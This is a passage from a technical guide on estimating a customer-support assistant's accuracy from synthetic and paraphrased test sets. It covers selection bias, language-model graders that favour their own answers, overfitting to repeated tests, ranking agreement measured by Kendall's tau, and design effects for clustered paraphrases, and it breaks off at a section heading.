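Resolved tickets are convenient seeds because the human agent's reply supplies the label. Tickets from customers who gave up, or whose problem took several messages to understand, are harder to label, so teams tend to leave them out. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tickets are clear and resolved, and the assistant would get 90% of those right but only 65% of the other 400. A test built from the 600 would score it at 90%, though its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 80%. Paraphrasing would preserve the error because a faithful rewording of a clear message is usually clear too.

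The closest evidence comes from tests of search systems. For *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, professional assessors reviewed 97 synthetic queries derived from documents. They removed any that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant documents, which left 31. Search systems of every type scored higher on the synthetic queries than on real ones. The selection may have contributed to the higher scores, but the synthetic queries also differed from the real ones in other ways, such as length.

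Muhamed and colleagues deliberately started one of their two test sets from questions that all the leading models they tested had answered correctly, so that they could attribute any later failure to their alterations. That makes sense for measuring the effect of a change, but it would give a poor estimate of overall accuracy, because those models had scored 100% on the questions before the alterations.

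### One model in several roles

The same language model can write the paraphrases, run the assistant and grade its answers. The model may then grade all answers too leniently, which raises every score, or favour its own answers (*same-model bias*), which can also make a worse assistant rank first.

#### Separate estimates for the writer and the grader

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates the effects of who wrote the queries and who graded the results. The data came from TREC Deep Learning 2023, a public competition for search systems. People wrote 51 of the 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older and smaller language model, wrote 13. The two models based their queries on documents. Professional assessors and GPT-4 both graded the passages that the systems found.

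The researchers fitted a *linear mixed-effects model*, a regression that gives each search system its own baseline and estimates how much each factor changes a score when the others stay fixed. The 5,740 observations are the scores of 35 systems on 82 queries under two sets of grades. They ran the analysis once for NDCG and once for MAP, which has the same range and also rewards relevant passages near the top, but treats each passage as either relevant or not.

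| Factor | Change in NDCG | Change in MAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 grades instead of people | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query (people grade) | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Further change if GPT-4 both wrote the query and grades | −0.040 | +0.026 |
| Further change if GPT-4 grades a system that uses GPT | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Further change if GPT-4 grades a system that uses T5 | +0.008 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) |
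| Further change if GPT-4 grades a system that uses both | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.027 |

Changing the grader had the largest effect. The figure of 0.207 applies to systems that use neither GPT nor T5 and also depends on features such as query length, so it isn't the average gap. Still, GPT-4 was clearly more lenient than the assessors. It gave some relevance to 42% of the passages they marked irrelevant, based on its grades for these queries published earlier in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*.

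The effect of the writer was smaller and is less certain. GPT-4's queries raised NDCG by 0.059 when people graded, but by only 0.019 when GPT-4 also did the grading. Both estimates come from 18 queries. The regression includes a baseline for each system but not for each query, so it treats the 70 scores on a single easy query as largely separate evidence, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

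The evidence for same-model bias is weaker still. GPT-4's grades gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on MAP but no significant advantage on NDCG, and they lowered the MAP of systems that combined GPT with T5. The regression also has no term for whether GPT-4's *queries* favour GPT-based systems. Rahmani and colleagues relied on scatter plots for that, and concluded that both the queries and the grades favoured GPT-based systems.

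#### Why two earlier studies found little bias

Two studies from 2024, with several of the same authors, had reached the opposite conclusion. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* reported little to no bias towards systems that used the same model as the query writer. It used the same 82 queries as the later study, so the difference lies mainly in the analysis. It relied on scatter plots of each system's average score, while the later study added the regression on scores for individual queries. The earlier and later studies also drew different conclusions from similar plots, so the plots alone can't settle the question.

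Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynDL*, used much more data, with 1,988 queries from five years of the competition and 637,063 relevance labels from GPT-4. They also judged bias from a plot, and found that GPT-based systems did not rise in rank under GPT-4's labels. However, a system's score can be inflated without its rank changing. The top five systems in the official 2023 results were also the top five in *SynDL*, in the same order, and a system that is already first can't rise further.

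All three studies tested search systems and used synthetic queries generated from documents. The writer may matter less for seeded paraphrases, because the customer has already supplied the request and much of the wording. The judges' leniency should carry over more directly, since it also appears with real queries. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had four small models judge whether passages were relevant to queries from the 2019 and 2020 competitions. The models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%.

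#### Newer models grading their own answers

Studies of answer grading have found clearer same-model bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was positive for every model and reached 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced the gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding them offers little protection.

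The effect on scores was less consistent. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other graders did, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less. Terra still ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the others did, so it probably grades strictly but favours its own answers. A shop that used Terra both to answer inquiries and to grade the answers could therefore get a score that is too low. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which grader's scores were closest to correct.

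*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias extends to other models in the same family. The study tested four older open-weight families, and no model graded its own answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from graders in the same family than from graders in other families.

The study also shows that good answers can easily be mistaken for bias. When the researchers compared each grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When the researchers instead compared different graders' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

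*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own writing. It reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. The models did share a preference for model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

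These results don't contradict the medical study, which used newer models and compared model answers with one another. But they suggest that a grader from another company won't remove every bias. If the shop compares its assistant's answers with those of its human agents, any model grading them might favour the assistant's, so people should grade at least some of the pairs.

#### Changing one role at a time

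Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured separately how writing a test and grading it affect a model's ranking. They used three models that translated from four less widely used languages into English. When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher out of three on texts it had written itself than on texts by the other two. When the model also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

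The bias was mostly smaller with chat prompts in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 had almost no advantage when each model both wrote the prompts and graded the answers. GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.21 places higher, nearly the same as with prompts in Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia. The models wrote these prompts from scratch, so the effect may be weaker for seeded paraphrases. A shop whose customers write in less common languages has more reason to check for this bias.

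To run a similar check, the shop can have two models each write paraphrases of the same seeds, then have both models grade all the answers. These invented scores are for an assistant that runs on model A:

| Writer of the paraphrases | Graded by model A | Graded by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 82% |
| Model B | 86% | 80% |

Using model A as the writer adds two points, and using it as the grader adds six. To find out whether the six points come from leniency or same-model bias, the shop needs a second assistant that runs on model B. If model A also scores that assistant six points higher than model B does, model A is more lenient. If the gap is only one point, the other five points come from the two models favouring their own answers. Neither grader is necessarily right, so a person should also grade a sample without seeing the models' grades.

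Some comparisons avoid the problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 both to answer and to grade, but compared different setups of the same assistant. Because GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers, a general preference for its own writing shouldn't favour any one setup. That preference could still raise every setup's score, which matters to a manager deciding whether 88% is good enough for launch.

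### Tuning on the test paraphrases

Developers who run the same test after every change gradually fit the assistant to it, even if they don't mean to. For example, they might notice that paraphrases of seed 017 fail because the help article says "package" but not "parcel", and add the missing word. All nine paraphrases then pass, and customers with missing parcels benefit too. But the test now overstates accuracy on other requests, where the articles still lack the customers' words.

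Picking the highest-scoring of many versions also overstates its accuracy, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose developers test 20 versions of the assistant, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 200 independent questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. This assumes the versions' errors are unrelated. In practice, they fail on many of the same questions, which makes the gain smaller.

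A larger test doesn't solve the problem. Muhamed and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that a fixed test of *n* independent items is off by more than ε:

$$2\exp\left(-2n(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2\right)$$

Here Δ is the gap between accuracy on the kind of questions the test was built from and the accuracy the team wants to know. With 2,000 items and ε at five points, the limit is below 0.01% if there is no gap, but 40% if the gap is three points. The formula applies only while Δ is smaller than ε, so once the gap reaches five points it gives no guarantee, however many items the test has.

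Muhamed and colleagues recommend generating fresh items for each round of testing. Fresh paraphrases of old seeds only partly solve the problem, because adding "parcel" to the article would also make new paraphrases of seed 017 pass. The shop should instead withhold a random selection of seeds, and all their paraphrases, from the developers. If the assistant scores 91% on the seeds the developers use and 82% on the withheld ones, tuning is a likely cause of the gap, unless the test is so small that chance could explain it.

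### Faults that make the score too low

If a paraphrase no longer matches its label, the test can record a sensible reply as a failure. Using the same model to write and check the paraphrases may let more of these mismatches through. When Muhamed and colleagues had models check altered test items, the models passed 91.0% of their own items on average, compared with 82.1% in cross-checks by other models. Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception, with 75.7% for its own items and 97.3% in cross-checks.

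Unrealistic style also lowers the score. In the earlier example of typing errors, if 40% of the test's paraphrases had errors but only 5% of customers' messages did, the test would understate search success by about five percentage points.

Incomplete labels can make scores too low, especially for a new system. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested Rank1, a reranker that reasons before it decides, on real queries from the 2019 competition. People had judged only 85% of the passages in its top ten, compared with 96% for an older reranker, RankLLaMA-7B, so the researchers think Rank1's score was probably too low. The same could happen at a shop that labels correct articles by reading the old assistant's search results, because a new assistant may find good articles that nobody has labelled.

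Using the assistant's own reranker to fill these gaps could make the score too high instead. Meng and colleagues found that rerankers used as graders tended to score themselves and other rerankers in their family highest.

Graders can also be too strict. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports that language models judge relevance less reliably for ambiguous and policy-related queries, and that they sometimes reject relevant documents. Questions about returns and refunds may therefore need more human grading than questions about opening hours.

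A person can find out which of these faults matter most by reading 50 randomly chosen failures and noting whether the assistant, the label or the grader was wrong in each. To find undeserved passes, they also need to read a sample of answers that the grader marked correct.

### When opposite errors cancel

A test's overall score can be right even if the test has two serious faults. The assistant that answers 90% of answerable inquiries and correctly declines 40% of unanswerable ones has a true accuracy of 75%. The shop tests it on 600 paraphrases, all labeled answerable, but rewording has made 100 of the labels wrong. The assistant gets 450 of the 500 valid items right, and the grader marks its answers to the other 100 wrong. The score is 450 out of 600, which is also 75%.

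If the shop compared only this total with a sample of real inquiries, it would conclude that the test was accurate. But the agreement wouldn't survive a change to either the test or the assistant:

| Change | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| The team repairs the 100 labels | 90% | 75% |
| The assistant correctly declines 80% of unanswerable inquiries instead of 40% | 75% | 87% |

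Repairing the labels improves the test items but makes the assistant's score 15 points too high. The score doesn't change when the assistant gets better at handling unanswerable inquiries, even though this helps customers.

Something similar may have happened with Claude Opus 5 in the study by Ansari and colleagues. It ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other graders did, but scored them only 0.02 points higher on the five-point scale. Strict grading may have offset its preference for its own answers. If so, its scores for other models' answers would be too low.

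The shop can find both faults in its test by scoring answerable and unanswerable inquiries separately. The assistant would score 75% on answerable paraphrases and 90% on answerable real messages, which points to the broken labels. It would score 40% on unanswerable real messages, but the shop would have no test score to compare this with because the test has no unanswerable inquiries.

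## Whether synthetic questions rank competing systems correctly

A shop that only has to choose between two assistants needs synthetic questions that rank them correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that bias in synthetic test data can significantly affect a system's absolute score but may matter less when comparing systems.

### The equal-bias argument

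The argument assumes that the test inflates every system's score by about the same amount. Let *t* be a system's score on real inquiries and *b* the number of points that the synthetic test adds to it. System A's lead over system B on the test is then

$$(t_A+b_A)-(t_B+b_B)=(t_A-t_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

If synthetic questions bias the scores of systems A and B by the same amount, A's lead on the test equals its true lead. If the bias favors B, A still ranks first as long as B's extra bias is smaller than A's true lead.

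In this invented table, the shop compares two embedding models, and later compares embedding search with hybrid search.

| System | Hit@5, real inquiries | Points added by the test | Hit@5, synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model A | 72% | 11 | 83% |
| Embedding model B | 66% | 12 | 78% |
| Embedding search | 72% | 8 | 80% |
| Hybrid search | 70% | 14 | 84% |

The test inflates both embedding models' scores by similar amounts, so the shop picks the better one. But it favors hybrid search over embedding search by six points, because the synthetic questions are long and precise and give BM25 more words to match. Hybrid search is actually two points worse, so the shop picks the wrong system. Kucia and Gawlik gave the same explanation for the ranking inversion they claimed in their student chatbot study, although that inversion rested on a gap of only three real questions.

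A biased test is therefore safest for choosing between systems that perform very differently, but teams usually need the most help choosing between systems that perform similarly.

### Kendall's tau with four systems

To compare two rankings, researchers usually calculate Kendall's τ, which *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* defines as

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

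Here *n* is the number of systems, a concordant pair is in the same order in both rankings, and a discordant pair is in opposite orders. Suppose four systems rank A, B, C, D on real inquiries and A, C, B, D on synthetic ones. Of the six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), only BC is discordant, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

A single τ from four or five systems is weak evidence that synthetic questions rank them correctly, however high it is. Without ties, four systems allow only seven values of τ: 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1. Five systems allow eleven. A test that ordered four systems at random would reach 0.67 or more one time in six.

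For comparison, changing only the judges has a small effect on rankings. In a 1999 question-answering competition described in the same paper, rankings based on one judge per question had an average τ of 0.956 with the official rankings, which used three judges per question.

Kendall's τ counts every swap equally. *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) notes that some ranking errors are worse than others, though its own conclusions held up under an alternative measure. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and a shop will deploy only the system that ranks first in the test. The shop loses nothing if the test swaps C and D. If the test swaps A and B, the shop deploys B, and if A is five points better with customers, it loses those five points. The shop should therefore look at that loss as well as τ.

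### Retrieval settings and language models

The most relevant test of complete assistants comes from van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* They used a commercial platform made by Pegasystems, where two of them worked, and four sets of real questions. Two sets were samples of 100 questions each from SQuAD and ASQA, which are public datasets based on Wikipedia. The other two came from assistants that Pegasystems had deployed internally, with 94 questions about a software product called Launchpad and 99 about sales. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions, with reference answers, from the documents in each of the four collections.

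In the first experiment, the researchers kept the language model fixed and varied the search. The assistant could use one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. They ranked these four settings on the real and synthetic questions with several measures, and calculated τ for each. These are averages over the four collections:

| Measure | What it assesses | Average τ |
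|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences that the answer shares with the reference answer | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | Similarity of the two answers' embeddings | 0.67 |
| Context Precision | Whether relevant passages rank near the top, as judged by a model | 0.08 |

An average of 0.67 corresponds to one swapped pair out of six in each collection. The researchers ran no significance test because they had so few systems, but agreement across four collections is more informative than agreement in one. If the test had ordered the settings at random, the average τ would have reached 0.83 less than once in a thousand tries. BLEU's figure is probably somewhat inflated, though, because BLEU was the best of several measures.

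The comparison was also easy. Assistants with more passages usually scored higher on both kinds of question, and even a test that isn't very realistic can detect that ten passages are better than one. This good agreement doesn't establish that synthetic questions can distinguish between two embedding models that each return five passages.

Context Precision is an example of unequal bias. It was high for every setting on the synthetic questions, because the top passage was usually relevant and contained enough to answer them. On most sets of real questions, the one-passage setting scored clearly lower than the others. A shop that relied on this measure and synthetic questions might conclude that one passage is enough.

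In the second experiment, the researchers kept the search the same and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The sales test did not include Llama. This time, the rankings on real and synthetic questions differed substantially. Several combinations of measure and collection gave a low or negative τ, and the few high values followed no clear pattern.

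van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were mostly narrower than the real ones, which leaves less room for different good answers. In ASQA, for instance, a real question asks how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year, while a synthetic one asks which award an actor won at a particular film festival. GPT-4o may also have benefited from same-model bias, since it wrote the synthetic questions and reference answers. But the rankings also disagreed on two measures that don't use a reference answer, so the style of those answers can't be the whole explanation.

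The rankings on real questions may be wrong too. For the two company collections, experts made the reference answers by editing the deployed assistants' replies, so measures of similarity to those answers could favour a language model that writes like the one the assistants used.

With about 100 questions, chance can also affect the ranking. Suppose the better of two models typically gets ten questions right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens on six. The worse model would come first in about one test in eight, even if every question was real. The poor agreement in the second experiment is still a good reason not to choose a language model on synthetic questions alone, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the questions being synthetic.

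### Four embedding models on a support bot

Hong, Troynikov and colleagues (2025) compared embedding models on real and generated questions for WandBot, a technical support bot, in *Generative Benchmarking*. WandBot answers questions about the documentation of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Chroma, which published the report, had an interest in a favourable result because it sells retrieval software and released code for generating such tests.

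The researchers started with 2,003 distinct user questions from 2023. They examined 693 by hand and found a matching document for 560, then weighted those 560 questions so that common topics counted for more. For the synthetic set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet removed unsuitable documents, such as funding news, and then wrote one question for each of the remaining 8,490. Its prompt included a description of the bot and some real user questions as examples of style.

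Each question had one labelled document, so Recall@10 here is the same as Hit@10.

| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 67.0% | 67.9% | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 55.2% | 60.2% | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 51.1% | 53.2% | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 43.9% | 53.0% | 0.282 | 0.397 |

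Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the real ones. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets by Recall@10 (τ = 1), but the bottom two swapped places by NDCG@10 (τ = 0.67). A team that used the generated questions to pick one model would have picked voyage-3-large, which was also the best on real questions.

The bias varied widely between models, however. The generated questions added 9.1 points to the Recall@10 of text-embedding-3-small but only 0.9 to that of voyage-3-large. The ranking stayed the same because the real gaps between models were large enough. At the bottom of the table, though, jina-embeddings-v3's lead over text-embedding-3-small shrank from 7.2 points on real questions to 0.2 on generated ones.

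The two models' NDCG scores differed by less than 0.01 on the generated questions, but jina-embeddings-v3 led by 0.059 on real ones. Hong and colleagues play down the reversal because the scores were close, which is true only of the generated questions. A team that treated the models as tied and chose text-embedding-3-small for another reason, such as price, would have found the right document for about seven fewer users in every hundred.

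Giving Claude style examples and a description of the bot improved the scores more clearly than the ranking. Without them, the ranking was still similar, but the scores were further above those for real questions. The researchers also measured how similar questions were to their documents, and compared the distributions for synthetic and real questions using *KL divergence*, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.159 with the description and examples and 0.207 without them. Because the researchers added both at once, these results don't show how much the examples alone helped.

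The generated questions were also a better guide to choosing an embedding model than a public benchmark was. On the English tasks of MTEB, a widely used set of tests for embedding models, jina-embeddings-v3 consistently beats text-embedding-3-large. On WandBot's documents, it did worse than text-embedding-3-large with both real and generated questions.

This was the only production dataset in the report, and the test covered search but not answers. The researchers left out the 133 real questions without a matching document, about 19% of those they examined. The results therefore don't show which system would handle unanswerable inquiries best.

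### Questions that the generator has seen before

Some of the agreement between real and generated questions in public datasets may arise because the model has memorized the real ones. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a document and asked for a question, it sometimes reproduced the dataset's own question exactly or almost exactly. This happened with all nine public datasets they tested.

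In the English Wikipedia set, 11.9% of the generated questions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the original. These were not necessarily all memorised, since almost anyone given a passage about where *Deliverance* was filmed might ask where it was filmed. Memorisation is a more likely explanation for an exact match with a long, detailed question about how the SR-25 rifle was changed for US special forces.

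A test made of questions the model remembers will agree with the original test, but that agreement is little evidence of how well the method would work on a company's private documents. To reduce copying, the researchers put the original question in the prompt and told the model to write a different one. Average similarity to the original fell from 0.716 to 0.628.

With these new questions, the ranking depended on the cutoff. In English, five embedding models ranked in the same order on original and generated questions for Recall@1, but one of the ten pairs swapped at cutoffs of three, five and ten. In Portuguese, voyage-3-large came second of four on Recall@10 with the original questions and last with the generated ones, where the bottom three scored within about a point of each other. Almost every model had found the right passage by the tenth result, so their scores differed little. A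 shop with such an easy test would do better to compare its systems at a stricter cutoff, as long as the assistant doesn't depend on passages further down.

### Larger comparisons of search systems

Studies with more systems give a more precise τ, but they test only search. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers queries from people who can't remember something's name and describe it instead, much as a customer might describe a product. GPT-4o wrote queries from summaries of Wikipedia pages in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For comparison, the researchers collected real queries from question-and-answer websites and filled any gaps with translations of English ones.

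Across 27 search systems, average τ ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, so between 28% and 13% of system pairs swapped places. On the full set of pages, using an English prompt instead of one in the language being tested raised τ for Japanese from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered it for Chinese from 0.74 to 0.65. A team without real queries couldn't have known which prompt to use.

The choice of statistic also affects how strong the agreement looks. With the Japanese prompt, the systems' scores on real and synthetic queries had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 but a τ of only 0.45. He and colleagues rely on τ because outliers can distort Pearson's correlation. A few very good or very bad systems may have produced the high Pearson correlation, while the order of the others was much less reliable.

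*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* reports better agreement for 31 systems on document-derived queries. The τ was 0.815 with human relevance labels and 0.857 with GPT-4's labels. It dropped to 0.157 when the only passage counted as correct was the one GPT-4 or T5 had used to write the query. Many document-derived tests have only this kind of label, so a team may get a much better ranking by labelling the other relevant passages.

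The evidence is weaker for need-derived queries. Ma and colleagues ranked three keyword-based search methods on each of their 100 topics, using both human and generated queries. The average τ between the two rankings was 0.49 with the restrictive prompt and 0.31 with the expert prompt. It was positive for 81% and 70% of topics respectively, where random ordering would give 50%. A team would normally average over many topics before ranking its systems, which should give a steadier order than any single topic.

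Synthetic queries can produce average scores close to those from real queries and still rank systems in the wrong order. *Validating Simulations of User Query Variants* (Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer, 2022) compared queries simulated without a language model with one user's queries on 50 topics. The user's first queries had an average NDCG of 0.445, compared with 0.390 for simulated queries made from the topic descriptions and 0.547 for those made from words in the relevant documents. The topic-based queries came closer to the user's score but didn't preserve the order of the systems. The document-based queries ordered the systems acceptably up to about the sixth query per topic. The systems were different settings of one search method, so the result is more an illustration than a general rule.

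A team can't assume that synthetic wording always favours the same search method. In another small study, *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) compared 100 tip-of-the-tongue queries from a public competition with new ones that language models wrote about the same Wikipedia articles. BM25 and a system that asked a language model for article titles each did about equally well on both sets. Embedding search found significantly more of the right articles within the top 1,000 on the competition's queries than on the new ones. The new queries would therefore have understated the value of embedding search, whereas the synthetic questions in the shop's invented comparison exaggerated the value of hybrid search.

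### Choices that synthetic questions can support

The evidence best supports using synthetic questions to rule out clearly inferior search settings and embedding models. In the WandBot results, the bias in Recall@10 differed between models by as much as 8.2 points. A difference that large could have reversed a true lead of eight points if it had favoured the weaker model. Results from one support bot aren't enough to set a general threshold for how large a lead must be, but a lead of two or three points on generated questions is clearly too small to justify choosing a model.

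Using synthetic questions to choose between keyword, embedding and hybrid search is riskier, because these methods respond differently to length and vocabulary. The experiment by van Elburg and colleagues gives little reason to trust a synthetic ranking of language models. A team could use synthetic questions to narrow ten search configurations to three, then compare those three, and any candidate language models, on real inquiries, with people grading a sample of the answers.

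### Whether seeded paraphrases should do better

The comparisons of generated and real questions above all used document-derived questions, need-derived questions, or simulated queries that no language model wrote. Seeded paraphrases should reduce two sources of bias toward particular systems. They keep the customers' mix of requests, so a system that is good at rare topics gets no unfair advantage. They also start from a customer's words instead of the article's, which should reduce the extra help BM25 gets.

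The closest test is the user-profile study by Alaofi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reworded real search queries. The rankings of 15 systems were fairly similar across profiles, with average τ values of 0.69 to 0.77.

The study also checks the equal-bias premise fairly directly. The researchers used an analysis of variance to measure how much the profile changed scores overall and how much that change differed between systems. On their scale, 0.14 or more is a large effect and 0.06 or less is a small one. The profile had a large effect, but its interaction with the system was only 0.010 for the 2021 queries and 0.016 for the 2022 queries, so rewording raised or lowered most systems' scores together. This is encouraging on average, but there were exceptions, such as the voice-user profile in the 2021 set, which changed the ranking substantially compared with the seeds.

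But these rankings came only from GPT-4's variants and their seeds, not from other people's wordings of the same requests. If GPT-4 avoided some wording that real users favour, every profile could produce the same wrong order. A direct test would be to collect several customers' messages about each request, paraphrase some of them, and check whether systems rank in the same order on the paraphrases as on the remaining messages. No such test of customer inquiries seems to have been published.

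Seeded paraphrases could still favour one system over another. If the model expands "says delivered, no parcel" into a full sentence, hybrid search may gain more than embedding search. If there are only a few seeds, one system may happen to suit them, and the paraphrases will then repeat that advantage.

The shop can check whether rewording affects the two systems unequally by running both on the seeds as well as the paraphrases. Suppose embedding search scores 74% on the seeds and 71% on the paraphrases, while hybrid search scores 72% and 74%. Rewording has turned hybrid search's two-point deficit into a three-point lead. Before choosing hybrid search, the shop should find out whether customers write like the paraphrases or whether the model has just made their messages longer.

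## Estimating performance on real customers from a paraphrased test set

Suppose the shop has 1,000 valid paraphrases, ten for each of 100 seeds, and the assistant answers 90% of them correctly. Before using that score as a forecast, the shop needs to know how much chance could have affected it and how much the paraphrases differ from what customers will send.

### Why ten paraphrases are not ten independent questions

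The usual margin of error treats every result as independent. For 1,000 independent questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.9 points.

Paraphrases of one seed aren't independent, because they need the same article and the same answer. If the article on missing parcels is unclear, the assistant may fail on all ten paraphrases of a seed about a missing parcel, and the shop learns little from the tenth failure that it didn't learn from the first few.

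Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\,r$$

Here *m* is the number of paraphrases per seed and *r* is the correlation between results within a seed. Dividing the total number of paraphrases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. It equals the total number of paraphrases when *r* is 0 and the number of seeds when *r* is 1.

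These are the shop's invented results:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of seeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 72 |
| 9 | 14 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 5 |

If the shop picks two paraphrases of the same seed at random, the assistant gets both right 86.4% of the time. If the results were independent, the figure would be 81% (0.9²), and if they were perfectly correlated, it would be 90%. The actual figure is 60% of the way from 81% to 90%, so *r* is 0.6. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the effective sample size is 1,000/6.4, or about 156. This gives a 95% margin of 4.7 points, compared with 1.9 if all 1,000 results were independent.

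No published value of *r* for paraphrased customer inquiries seems to exist, but there are figures for other kinds of related questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 between school maths problems made from the same template. Across random draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed 250 maths questions that each appeared in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies an *r* of about 0.28. Translations and problems made from a template differ from paraphrases in many ways, so the shop should calculate *r* from its own results.

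It should also recalculate *r* after any major change to the assistant. Qiu found that the correlation between coding tasks from the same software project ranged from under 0.01 to over 0.07 across systems that attempted the same 500 tasks.

### More seeds or more paraphrases

With *n* seeds, *m* paraphrases of each and an accuracy of *p*, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

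Adding paraphrases shrinks only (1 − *r*)/*m*, whereas adding seeds shrinks the whole expression. The table shows the effect for an accuracy of 90% and an *r* of 0.6.

| Seeds | Paraphrases per seed | Total paraphrases | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 136 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 161 | 4.6 points |
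| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |

Even an unlimited number of paraphrases of 100 seeds would give only as much information as 167 independent questions (100/0.6). Running the same paraphrases again helps even less, because it averages out only the randomness in the assistant's answers.

New seeds cost more, since somebody has to find and label each one. If a seed costs *C* and each paraphrase costs *c* to generate and check, the variance formula gives the most precise score for a fixed budget when

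$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If a seed costs 20 times as much as a paraphrase and *r* is 0.6, the best number of paraphrases per seed is about four. A shop that already makes ten per seed would usually do better to spend the money on more seeds.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the shop checks the 1,000 answers for one serious error, promising a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and finds none. If *n* independent questions produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 1,000 independent questions, the limit would be 0.3%.

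But the request may mostly determine whether the assistant promises a refund. The shop would then have only 100 independent observations, and the limit would be about 3%. It can't use *r* to get a figure in between, because *r* is undefined when every result is the same. At 20,000 inquiries a month, a 3% rate would mean 600 wrong promises. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 seeds without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000, however many paraphrases the shop made of each.

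The limit also applies only to requests that are similar to the seeds and worded like the generator's paraphrases. If the assistant passes ten paraphrases of a single seed, it could still fail on 26% of the generator's other rewordings of that seed.

Common software can hide this uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero when a model gets every question right.

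### Calculating the margin by seed

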